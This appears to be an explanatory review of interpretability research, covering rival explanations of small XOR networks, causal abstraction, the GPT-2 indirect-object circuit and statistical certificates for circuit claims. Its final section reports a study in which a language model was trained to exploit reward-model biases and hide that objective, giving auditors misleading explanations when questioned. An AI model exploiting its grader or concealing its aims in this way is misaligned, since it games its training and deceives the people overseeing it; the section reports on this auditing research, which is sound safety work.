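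In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and tried assigning each intermediate step to different groups of units. They tested these mappings with interchange interventions, and called a mapping perfect if every intervention changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, after leaving out any that another mapping already included. All these explanations concern a single network with fixed weights, so they don't result from the reordering and rescaling of units that can hide a network's weights from an outside observer.

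### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, not counting networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the researchers had time to check only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

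A network that has to do several jobs has less spare capacity, so it might allow fewer explanations. To test this, the researchers trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations for each gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not after that. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more units, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

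Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they searched only the last part, from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each one still works when joined to the whole earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This result doesn't show how many algorithms there are, and a network that narrows to three units is very unlike a language model. The researchers reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why it would.

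Finding many circuits does not in itself mean finding many conflicting explanations. Adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Someone could consistently believe that each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR alone. The explanations conflict only if people claim that each circuit is the one the full network relies on.

### Two explanations of one circuit

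Méloux and colleagues list every interpretation of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. The circuit has two units in its first hidden layer, which we can call P and Q, and two in its second, R and S. Two of its 24 interpretations are:

- Explanation 1: P computes "not both" (it is 1 unless both inputs are 1), and Q computes "neither" (it is 1 only if both inputs are 0). R is 0 if P is 1 and Q is 0, and otherwise 1.
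- Explanation 2: P computes "neither", and Q computes "not both". R is 0 if Q is 1 and P is 0, and otherwise 1.

In both explanations, S is 1 if P or Q is 1, and the output is the opposite of R.

| Inputs | P and Q in Explanation 1 | P and Q in Explanation 2 | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

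Both explanations fit because P's activation has three levels. It is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one of them is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. If every activation above −0.003 counts as 1, P computes "not both", but if only those above 0.321 count as 1, it computes "neither". Q also has three levels, with possible boundaries at 0.230 and 0.693. Each unit may be more accurately described as a rough count of the ones in the input, but the search couldn't find this description because it allowed only two values per unit.

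The two explanations do conflict, because they predict different results from an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is (1, 1), and an experimenter gives P the activation it has for (0, 1). In Explanation 1, P changes from 0 to 1, so R becomes 0 and the output becomes 1. In Explanation 2, P is 0 for both inputs, so the output stays 0. The circuit-first search included no interventions of this kind, so it couldn't rule out either explanation.

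The algorithm-first search did include interventions on the full network, and its results count against Explanation 1. In one of the perfect mappings, P computes "at least one", Q computes "not both", and the output is 1 only if both are true. This mapping passed every test, so the output must stay 0 in the experiment above, where Q keeps its activation for (1, 1). The full network's first layer has a third unit, T, so the circuit might behave differently on its own. But researchers study circuits to learn about the full network, where the interventions favour Explanation 2.

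Many of the other interpretations differ even less. In Explanation 1 the output is the opposite of R, while in another interpretation it is 1 only if S is 1 and R is 0. These would disagree only if R and S were both 0, which no input produces. If we ignore differences of this kind, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

### How weak the tests were

The tests in the algorithm-first search could also have been stricter. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 logical formulas for XOR on this network, and four of them had perfect mappings, for a total of twelve mappings. Six of these are the other six with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, which is a harmless relabelling. The remaining six still include a real disagreement. One mapping places "at least one" in P and another places it in T, while both place "not both" in Q.

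Both mappings passed because the test, as Méloux and colleagues define it, changes only one variable at a time. Changing two at once would reject both:

1. Start with the input (0, 1) and give T its activation for (0, 0). The mapping that uses T predicts an output of 0. It passed every test of this kind, so the network must output 0.
2. Now start with (0, 0) and give P and Q their activations for (0, 1). All three units have the same activations as in step 1, so the network again outputs 0. But the mapping that uses P predicts 1, because "at least one" and "not both" should now both be true.
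3. Exchanging P and T in the first two steps gives the same argument against the mapping that uses T.

The large counts are therefore better evidence that the usual tests are weak than that the networks have thousands of equally good explanations. Stricter tests would rule out many of these explanations, and might even rule out every explanation in terms of two-valued gates. Méloux and colleagues also considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not identify a single one. They reasonably ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different account because it needs one more unit.

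### Whether several explanations are a problem

According to the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what they care about, even if there are others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* similarly rejects the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and recommends judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

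The pragmatic reply is convincing for explanations at different levels of detail. We can describe a network as adding on a circle, or also specify whether it averages or multiplies, and both descriptions may be true. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. Explanations 1 and 2 predict different results when someone changes P, so anyone who wants to control the network through P needs to know which is right. The pragmatic reply works best for explanations that agree about every input and every intervention, and the standard tests check only some inputs and interventions.

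In 2025, Neel Nanda and others defended a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose practical tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and measure progress by how well a method does on those tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the ultimate goal. They point to classifiers trained on a network's internal features, which have failed when the inputs changed. A pragmatist could reasonably answer that the researchers should have tested on more varied inputs, but choosing those inputs well requires some idea of the rival explanations.

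### Causal abstraction

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the theory of causal abstraction could lead to stricter criteria. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this theory to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In the simplest case, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and changing a group has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. This must hold for changes to several variables at once, so the definition would exclude both mappings that disagree about P and T.

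The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is "yes" for two identical shapes and two identical faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

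Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that implements this algorithm for four inputs, a₁ to a₄. Two of its units compute ReLU(a₁ − a₂) and ReLU(a₂ − a₁). Both are zero if a₁ and a₂ are equal, and otherwise one is positive, so together they correspond to the comparison of the first pair. Two more units do the same for a₃ and a₄. The base input 0, 0, 1, 1 gives "yes" because both pairs match. If we replace the activations of the first two units with those for an input that starts with 0, 1, the network outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts.

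Trained networks rarely keep each variable in separate units. For example, in the version of the small language model that stores s = a + b and d = a − b, changing a from 1 to 2 while b stays at 3 changes s from 4 to 5 and d from −2 to −1. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation of the activations before matching them to the algorithm. In a network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects, earlier work had found no match with separate groups of units, but rotating a layer's activations revealed a match. Rotations are linear, like the conversion from a and b to s and d. Most research of this kind has used only linear translations, although the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

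### What happens when any mapping is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. They considered interventions that use activations from real inputs, and made five assumptions:

- The possible inputs could in principle be listed one after another, as texts can.
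- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold all the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, under these assumptions every input has its own activations, so a mapping can use them to identify the input and assign the intermediate values the algorithm would have. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because the mapping requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

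The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so they also tried to learn mappings from examples. They scored each mapping by the success rate of its interchange interventions. In the task with two pairs of objects, linear mappings scored much lower in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network kept the comparisons. But non-linear mappings scored nearly perfectly in every layer, and the most complex ones scored over 80% on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed around 50% with every type of mapping, apparently because the mappings weren't powerful enough.

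Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording the order of the names. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at every size, including two sizes that cannot do the task even after training. These models fall outside the theorem, because it assumes that the network performs the task. The matches are no evidence that the models ran the algorithm, and the mappings had probably learned to do the task themselves.

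Allowing only linear mappings would avoid these results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear mapping's score followed the model's performance during training, as one would hope, though it was sometimes higher. But the restriction would miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store variables this way, although Geiger and colleagues know of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

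### Generalisation to new cases

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had shown that a sufficiently loose definition of computation makes it trivial to claim that an object runs a given program. They accept that, if any translation is allowed, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. But they deny that all these algorithms explain the network's behaviour, because people almost never want to explain only the cases they have already seen. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

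Suppose a child succeeds at the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. A mapping that covers only shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task, such as a change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira when the task is to check whether a price lies between two numbers.

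One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this answer. They trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low when tested on sentences with different names, so it had not found a variable for the order of names in general. But Geiger and colleagues go too far in writing that the experimenters could not learn the required mappings even with multi-layered networks. That was true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. The experimenters learned nearly perfect mappings for the others.

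Generalisation can also be hard to apply as a test. Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so the result depends on how different the new cases are. XOR has only four inputs, and Méloux and colleagues had already used all of them. To choose between explanations of an XOR network, researchers would have to test them on other kinds of new case, for example by changing two variables together or by training the network further and predicting what it learns.

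### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues try to prevent such disputes by asking researchers to match each claim to the type of evidence behind it. They use a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates questions about association, intervention and what would have happened in a particular case. The table applies it to their example of a language model that refuses some requests.

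| Type of evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses. | An observer can tell from this layer whether the model will refuse. | Whether the model computes the refusal in this layer |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. | The change affects refusals under the conditions tested. | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works on new kinds of request |
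| Counterfactual | The model complied with a harmful request, but a certain change would have made it refuse. | The change would have worked for that request. | Whether it would work for other requests |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might call a group of units "the circuit" for a behaviour after showing only that changing those units affects it. The proportion is uncertain because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues describe the mismatches as potential gaps and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

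They also maintain that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single input, because a researcher can run a network on it twice, once with some activations replaced and once without, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Choosing the replacement is harder, since setting the activations to zero may have a different effect from using those of another input.

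Méloux and colleagues' distinction between what is sufficient for a behaviour and what is necessary for it is more useful here. Each of the 85 perfect circuits is sufficient for XOR, but none is necessary, because the other 84 also compute it. If all 85 shared a connection, no circuit could compute XOR correctly without it, whichever interpretation of the units was right. Méloux and colleagues could check this because they had a complete list of circuits, but for a language model, certifying even a much weaker claim can take a lot of work.

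## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2, and what experiments can certify

A language model has far too many parts for anyone to list all its circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did for small networks that compute XOR. Researchers usually propose one circuit instead and test how well it works. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one that many others have since re-examined. It is in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads in 12 layers.

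### The name that occurs once

Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

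This measure is lenient because it ignores every word except the two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, and the gap may come from a stricter scoring rule or different sentences.

At least two rules would produce the right answers. The model might identify the subject of the last clause and choose the other person, or choose whichever name occurs only once. Wang and colleagues concluded that it roughly follows the second rule, finding the names, ruling out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

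### Seven groups of heads

The circuit has 26 attention heads. The table shows what each group does in the sentence about Mary and John.

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", they find the first "John" and pass on its position. |
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", they record that "John" came just before. |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they use that record to find the first "John", and also pass on its position. |
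| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, they collect this information and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject). |
| Name mover heads | At the last word, they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. |
| Negative name mover heads | They lower the logit of the name they attend to. |
| Backup name mover heads | They take over if someone removes the name movers. |

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the answer with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced what a single head sent along a chosen path with the value from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the path carried information the model needed. They found three name movers by testing the direct paths to the logits, then four S-inhibition heads by testing the paths into the name movers' attention.

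The S-inhibition heads could lead the model to "Mary" by signalling either "avoid John" or "avoid the second name in the sentence". Wang and colleagues tested which by changing what the duplicate token and induction heads sent to them. Changing the position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as changing the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore send mainly the position, although the S-inhibition heads also carry some information about the name.

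### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. For the first, faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers still came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Yet the backups matter, because the logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers removed all three name movers. They suspected that the model had learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random.

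The second test, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference. The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. Removing any one head made a difference of at least 1% when suitable other heads were already missing.

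Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to devise a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the words that introduce John and Mary. Both names then occur twice, but the answer is still "Mary". The model gave "John" the higher logit in 23.4% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence against the rule about grammatical subjects. But the model still gave the right name the higher logit in more than three-quarters of the sentences that repeated both names, and the rule about repeated names doesn't explain how. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

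Their account also covers only the attention heads. They left the blocks of ordinary units in place when they tested this account, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the blocks after the first layer.

### How the score depends on the method

The 87% figure depends on several choices about how to remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices while keeping the circuit the same. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Taking the replacement values from a single sentence instead of an average lowered it, and so did replacing values at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit had a larger logit difference than the full model, and others gave scores below 0%, where the circuit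 favoured the wrong name.

The circuit's score even depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after scoring. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we score each sentence separately, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that scoring each sentence first gave substantially higher results. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

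Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the fairest test cuts connections at those positions. The median score on that test was well above 100%, so it does not confirm the circuit either.

Other choices change what an experiment tests. Researchers can compile a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so that they know exactly how the transformer works. Miller and colleagues examined one that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing what this connection carries with its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems not to belong to the circuit, but replacing it with zeros removes the positions, which makes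 the connection seem essential. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits were imperfect when judged by the connections that matter when values are replaced with zeros, but perfect when judged by those that matter when values are replaced with ones from another input.

The same applies to indirect objects. Replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, so the test covers only the choice between names. Replacing them with zeros would also test the prediction that a name comes next. A faithfulness percentage is informative only if the researchers say which question they are asking.

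### Two networks with one output

Even with a fixed method, researchers have to decide how many trials are enough to support a claim. In a recent preprint, He and colleagues proposed a general answer. They begin with their looped network and one-way chain, for which no number of input–output trials is enough.

In the looped network, each of four units computes the parity of the other three, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. The units compute this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The network's input is the initial state of unit 1, and its output is the state of unit 1 two steps later. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold the parity of the other units' initial states. Unit 1 then takes the parity of these three results. Its own initial state enters this calculation three times, and each of the others enters twice. Pairs cancel in parity, so only the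 initial state of unit 1 remains.

The output therefore equals the input unless an odd number of the four reports were wrong. A unit that is right with probability p has a "fidelity" of 2p − 1, and multiplying the four fidelities gives 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. The output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578.

In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each correctly with probability 0.697. Unit 3 matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303², again about 0.578. The two values of 0.578 are exactly equal before rounding.

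The two networks are organised very differently. He and colleagues measure this with integrated information, a quantity that one contested theory identifies with consciousness. It is roughly how much the least damaging cut through a system reduces that system's influence on its own past and future states. The looped network has 0.28 bits of it, and the chain has zero because nothing feeds into unit 1, so cutting all the connections into that unit changes nothing.

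The outputs match only at this delay. One step after the input, unit 1 of the looped network and unit 2 of the chain can differ by 0.477 in their probability of being on. He and colleagues also prove that, for any network of this type and any delay chosen in advance, some one-way network gives the same outputs at that delay. The one-way network needs a new layer of units for each time step, so a longer delay requires a larger network.

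### The cost of a claim

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert a claim, such as "this network has more than 0.1 bits of integrated information". If the claim is false, the probability that the rule ever leads the experimenter to assert it must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. They usually set α at 0.05.

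The cost of a certificate depends on the rival mechanisms that would make the claim false. For each rival, one can calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results that the true mechanism produces and those the rival would produce. This average logarithm of a probability ratio measures how much evidence one trial provides against the rival. The information distance, D*, is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides her trials among the available experiments in the best way:

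D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ) ].

Here wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a, and Pₐ and Qₐ are the probabilities of its results under the true mechanism and the rival. (Strictly, the minimum also covers mechanisms that rivals approach without reaching.)

If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. The argument has three steps:

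1. The certificate always asserts the claim under the true mechanism, but with probability at most α under a rival. With α = 0.05, the assertion is at least 20 times as probable under the true mechanism.
2. The results that lead to the assertion must therefore carry, on average, evidence of at least log 20, or about 3.00, against every rival.
3. Against the hardest rival, each trial provides at most D* on average, so the number of trials times D* must be at least log(1/α).

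An experiment that only sets the input and reads the output gives D* = 0 for the looped network and the chain. Even if the looped network is the real one, the probability of certifying that its integrated information exceeds 0.1 bits is then at most 0.05. Recording one interior unit raises the evidence against the chain to about 0.18 per trial, so about 17 trials are enough for odds of 20 to 1.

Looking inside does not always help, though. In a five-unit parity network with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length depend on those two units' fidelities (twice the accuracy, minus one) only through their product. Units that are right 90% and 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) leave the same record as units that are right 82% and 75% of the time (0.64 × 0.5), although the integrated information may differ. An experimenter who can also set the state of one hidden unit can tell the two pairs apart.

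### A worked example

He and colleagues apply the same theory to circuits. They define circuit size as the smallest number of units for which the success rate of interchange interventions exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, circuit size ranged from two to four units across their thirty parity networks, although all were equally accurate.

Consider the claim that some set of at most three units has a success rate above 90%. In one parity network, partway through training, the best such set succeeded 94% of the time. The hardest rival is a network in which the rate is exactly 90%. A success is 0.94/0.90 times as probable under the true rate as under the rival, and a failure is 0.06/0.10 times as probable. The average evidence per trial is therefore

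D* = 0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) = 0.04088 − 0.03065 = 0.01023.

Dividing log 20, or 2.996, by 0.01023 gives a minimum of about 293 interventions. In simulations, certification took a median of 1,280, because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which of the 42 possible sets is the good one or how often it succeeds.

With a best rate of 92%, the minimum rises to 1,260 and the median to 5,810. With 91%, they are 5,230 and 22,500. Halving the gap to the threshold roughly quadruples both numbers, even though the claim is the same.

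### Three heads or two

For indirect objects, He and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the repeated name. For example, John gives a drink in the base sentence, and Mary gives it in the source sentence. They replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word of the base sentence with those from the source sentence, and counted a success if the model then gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

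They compared GPT-2 small with five models of nearly the same design from Stanford University. The five differ from one another only in their random seeds, but they were trained differently from GPT-2 small. The table gives success rates over 2,048 pairs of sentences.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed to exceed 90% | Heads needed to exceed 95% |
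|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small differs substantially from the others, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time. The exact circuit sizes are more fragile. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would add a head for three of the six models. In the model with seed 21, the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, because the best pair's success rate moved between 93.7% and 96.3%. As He and colleagues note, a tiny change in the network can change the reported circuit size.

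The three heads in GPT-2 small are among the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found by a different method. This overlap supports the earlier account of what those heads do. It also explains why three heads can be enough when the published circuit has 26. Wang and colleagues wanted every head that takes part in the task, whereas He and colleagues leave the rest of the model running, so their three heads only have to change which name the model picks.

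Certificates also protect against the common mistake of testing hundreds of sets of heads on the same sentences and reporting the best, which may have scored best by chance. With 100 pairs of sentences, this procedure produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, it still did so 16% of the time. With the certificate, there were no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the GPT-2 models.

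### Claims about larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each claim, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before the real test, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for claims about networks' internals to be falsifiable and reproducible, and recording claims beforehand is a sensible step towards that.

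Of the 223 claims audited, 220 were certified, each after between 32 and 45,329 interventions. The other three concerned the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. In those audits, the sets tested most often succeeded between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time, a margin too small to confirm with 200,000 interventions per claim.

The proportion is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers registered a claim only if the pilot estimate of the best set's success rate was above the threshold. Their predictions of how many interventions each claim would need are a better test of the theory. The actual number fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

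Showing that no smaller set would do takes many more interventions. A single good set of three heads shows that three are enough, but showing that three are necessary requires ruling out every single head and every pair. Ruling out all the pairs in a model took between about 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. Together, the two kinds of certificate established the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In one family of models, recalling capital cities took exactly two heads in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in both a smaller and a larger version.

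### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for indirect objects is a claim that some set of at most, say, three heads has a success rate above 90% on sentences generated in a particular way from only twelve templates. It does not cover other sentences. It also covers only one kind of intervention, exchanging heads' outputs at the last word, so Miller and colleagues' warning about method still applies. The 5% limit on errors holds for each claim separately, but establishing an exact circuit size requires two or three such claims.

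The researchers did the preprint's main checks themselves. They tested the certified sets on fresh sentences, where every set exceeded its threshold, and compared their software's outputs with those of a standard implementation. They say they will put the code in a public repository on publication, and the models are already public, so others can repeat the GPT-2 experiments. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which the preprint cites as a precedent, offers similar statistical guarantees for testing an explanation that someone has already proposed, but it does not check the preprint's results.

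Above all, finding a small set of heads that controls the answer does not identify the algorithm they use. In He and colleagues' sentence pairs, the repeated name changes from John to Mary, and the place where it first appears also changes, from second of the two names to first. Because both change together, the three heads would pass the test whether they carried the name to avoid or its position.

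A different source sentence could separate these hypotheses. Suppose the base is still "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but the source is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the repeated name in both, but he comes second in the base and first in the source. If the heads carry the name, the model should still answer "Mary" after the exchange. If they carry the position, it should avoid the first name in the base and answer "John". Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the heads carry both and that position has more influence. A certificate could establish how often each answer occurs, but someone first has to think of the two hypotheses and a source sentence for which they predict different answers.

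## Looking for a hidden objective in a language model

An objective here means a part of a language model's mechanism that steers its answers towards some result, even in situations that its training did not cover. The researchers who studied indirect objects already knew what GPT-2 was doing and wanted to know how. Someone looking for a hidden objective still has to find out what the model does in situations nobody has tried, and whether a single aim explains it.

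In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams that did not know the objective.

### A model that exploits its grader

Companies often train language models on human ratings. People rate a sample of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores some kinds of answer higher than people would, the language model can raise its score by giving more answers of those kinds.

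Marks and colleagues' model sought high scores in this way. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in three similar stages. They first trained the model on fictional documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or contain unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, and finally trained it not to admit its objective. After this training, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to admit its objective, even when the researchers had told the interrogator what the objective was. The model's own account was therefore even weaker evidence here than in the case of addition.

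The hidden objective appears in ordinary answers only as oddities. In one conversation, an explanation of photosynthesis gives the process's efficiency both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, then recommends two documentaries. The model may have picked up several unrelated habits, be trying to make its answers more helpful, or be seeking a high score. When the user asked about the odds, the finished model replied that it found them a helpful way to express probabilities. This reply sounds reasonable but supports the wrong explanation.

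To test whether the model had one aim or many habits, the researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these five, but training had never rewarded it for exploiting them. After the second stage, it exploited them more often too, which should not have happened if it had learned a separate habit for each rewarded bias. Evans proposed the same kind of test for his language of one hundred sentences.

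The researchers also tried a different second stage, in which the model learned only to imitate high-scoring answers, not to prefer them to low-scoring ones. This version generalised less well to the five biases, although it was trained on the same documents. An auditor who found the documents would therefore know what the model might have learned, but not whether this had become a general aim.

Imitation could explain even the five biases. The model may have learned from the documents that AI systems write this way, and may be copying them without seeking a high score. A better test would use a bias that appears only in the prompt, because a model that seeks high scores should exploit it, while a model that imitates the documents would have no reason to.

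### What the four teams could inspect

In Marks and colleagues' study, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data, as well as talk to it, found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features.

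United Nations University takes this result as a sign that audits can be effective. That is fair, but the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped, because the teams with access to the weights also had the training data. Someone who noticed the film recommendations could search the data for them, find a document that attributes them to reward models, and read about the other biases there, without examining any activations. To separate the effects of the weights and the data, the experimenters would have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. They would also have needed more teams, because if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the fourth team.

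A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability tools (tools for examining the model's internals) and searches of the training data were both key to finding the objective. This is some evidence that access to the weights helped beyond what the data alone provided, but it comes from one target model, which the researchers had also used while developing the agents.

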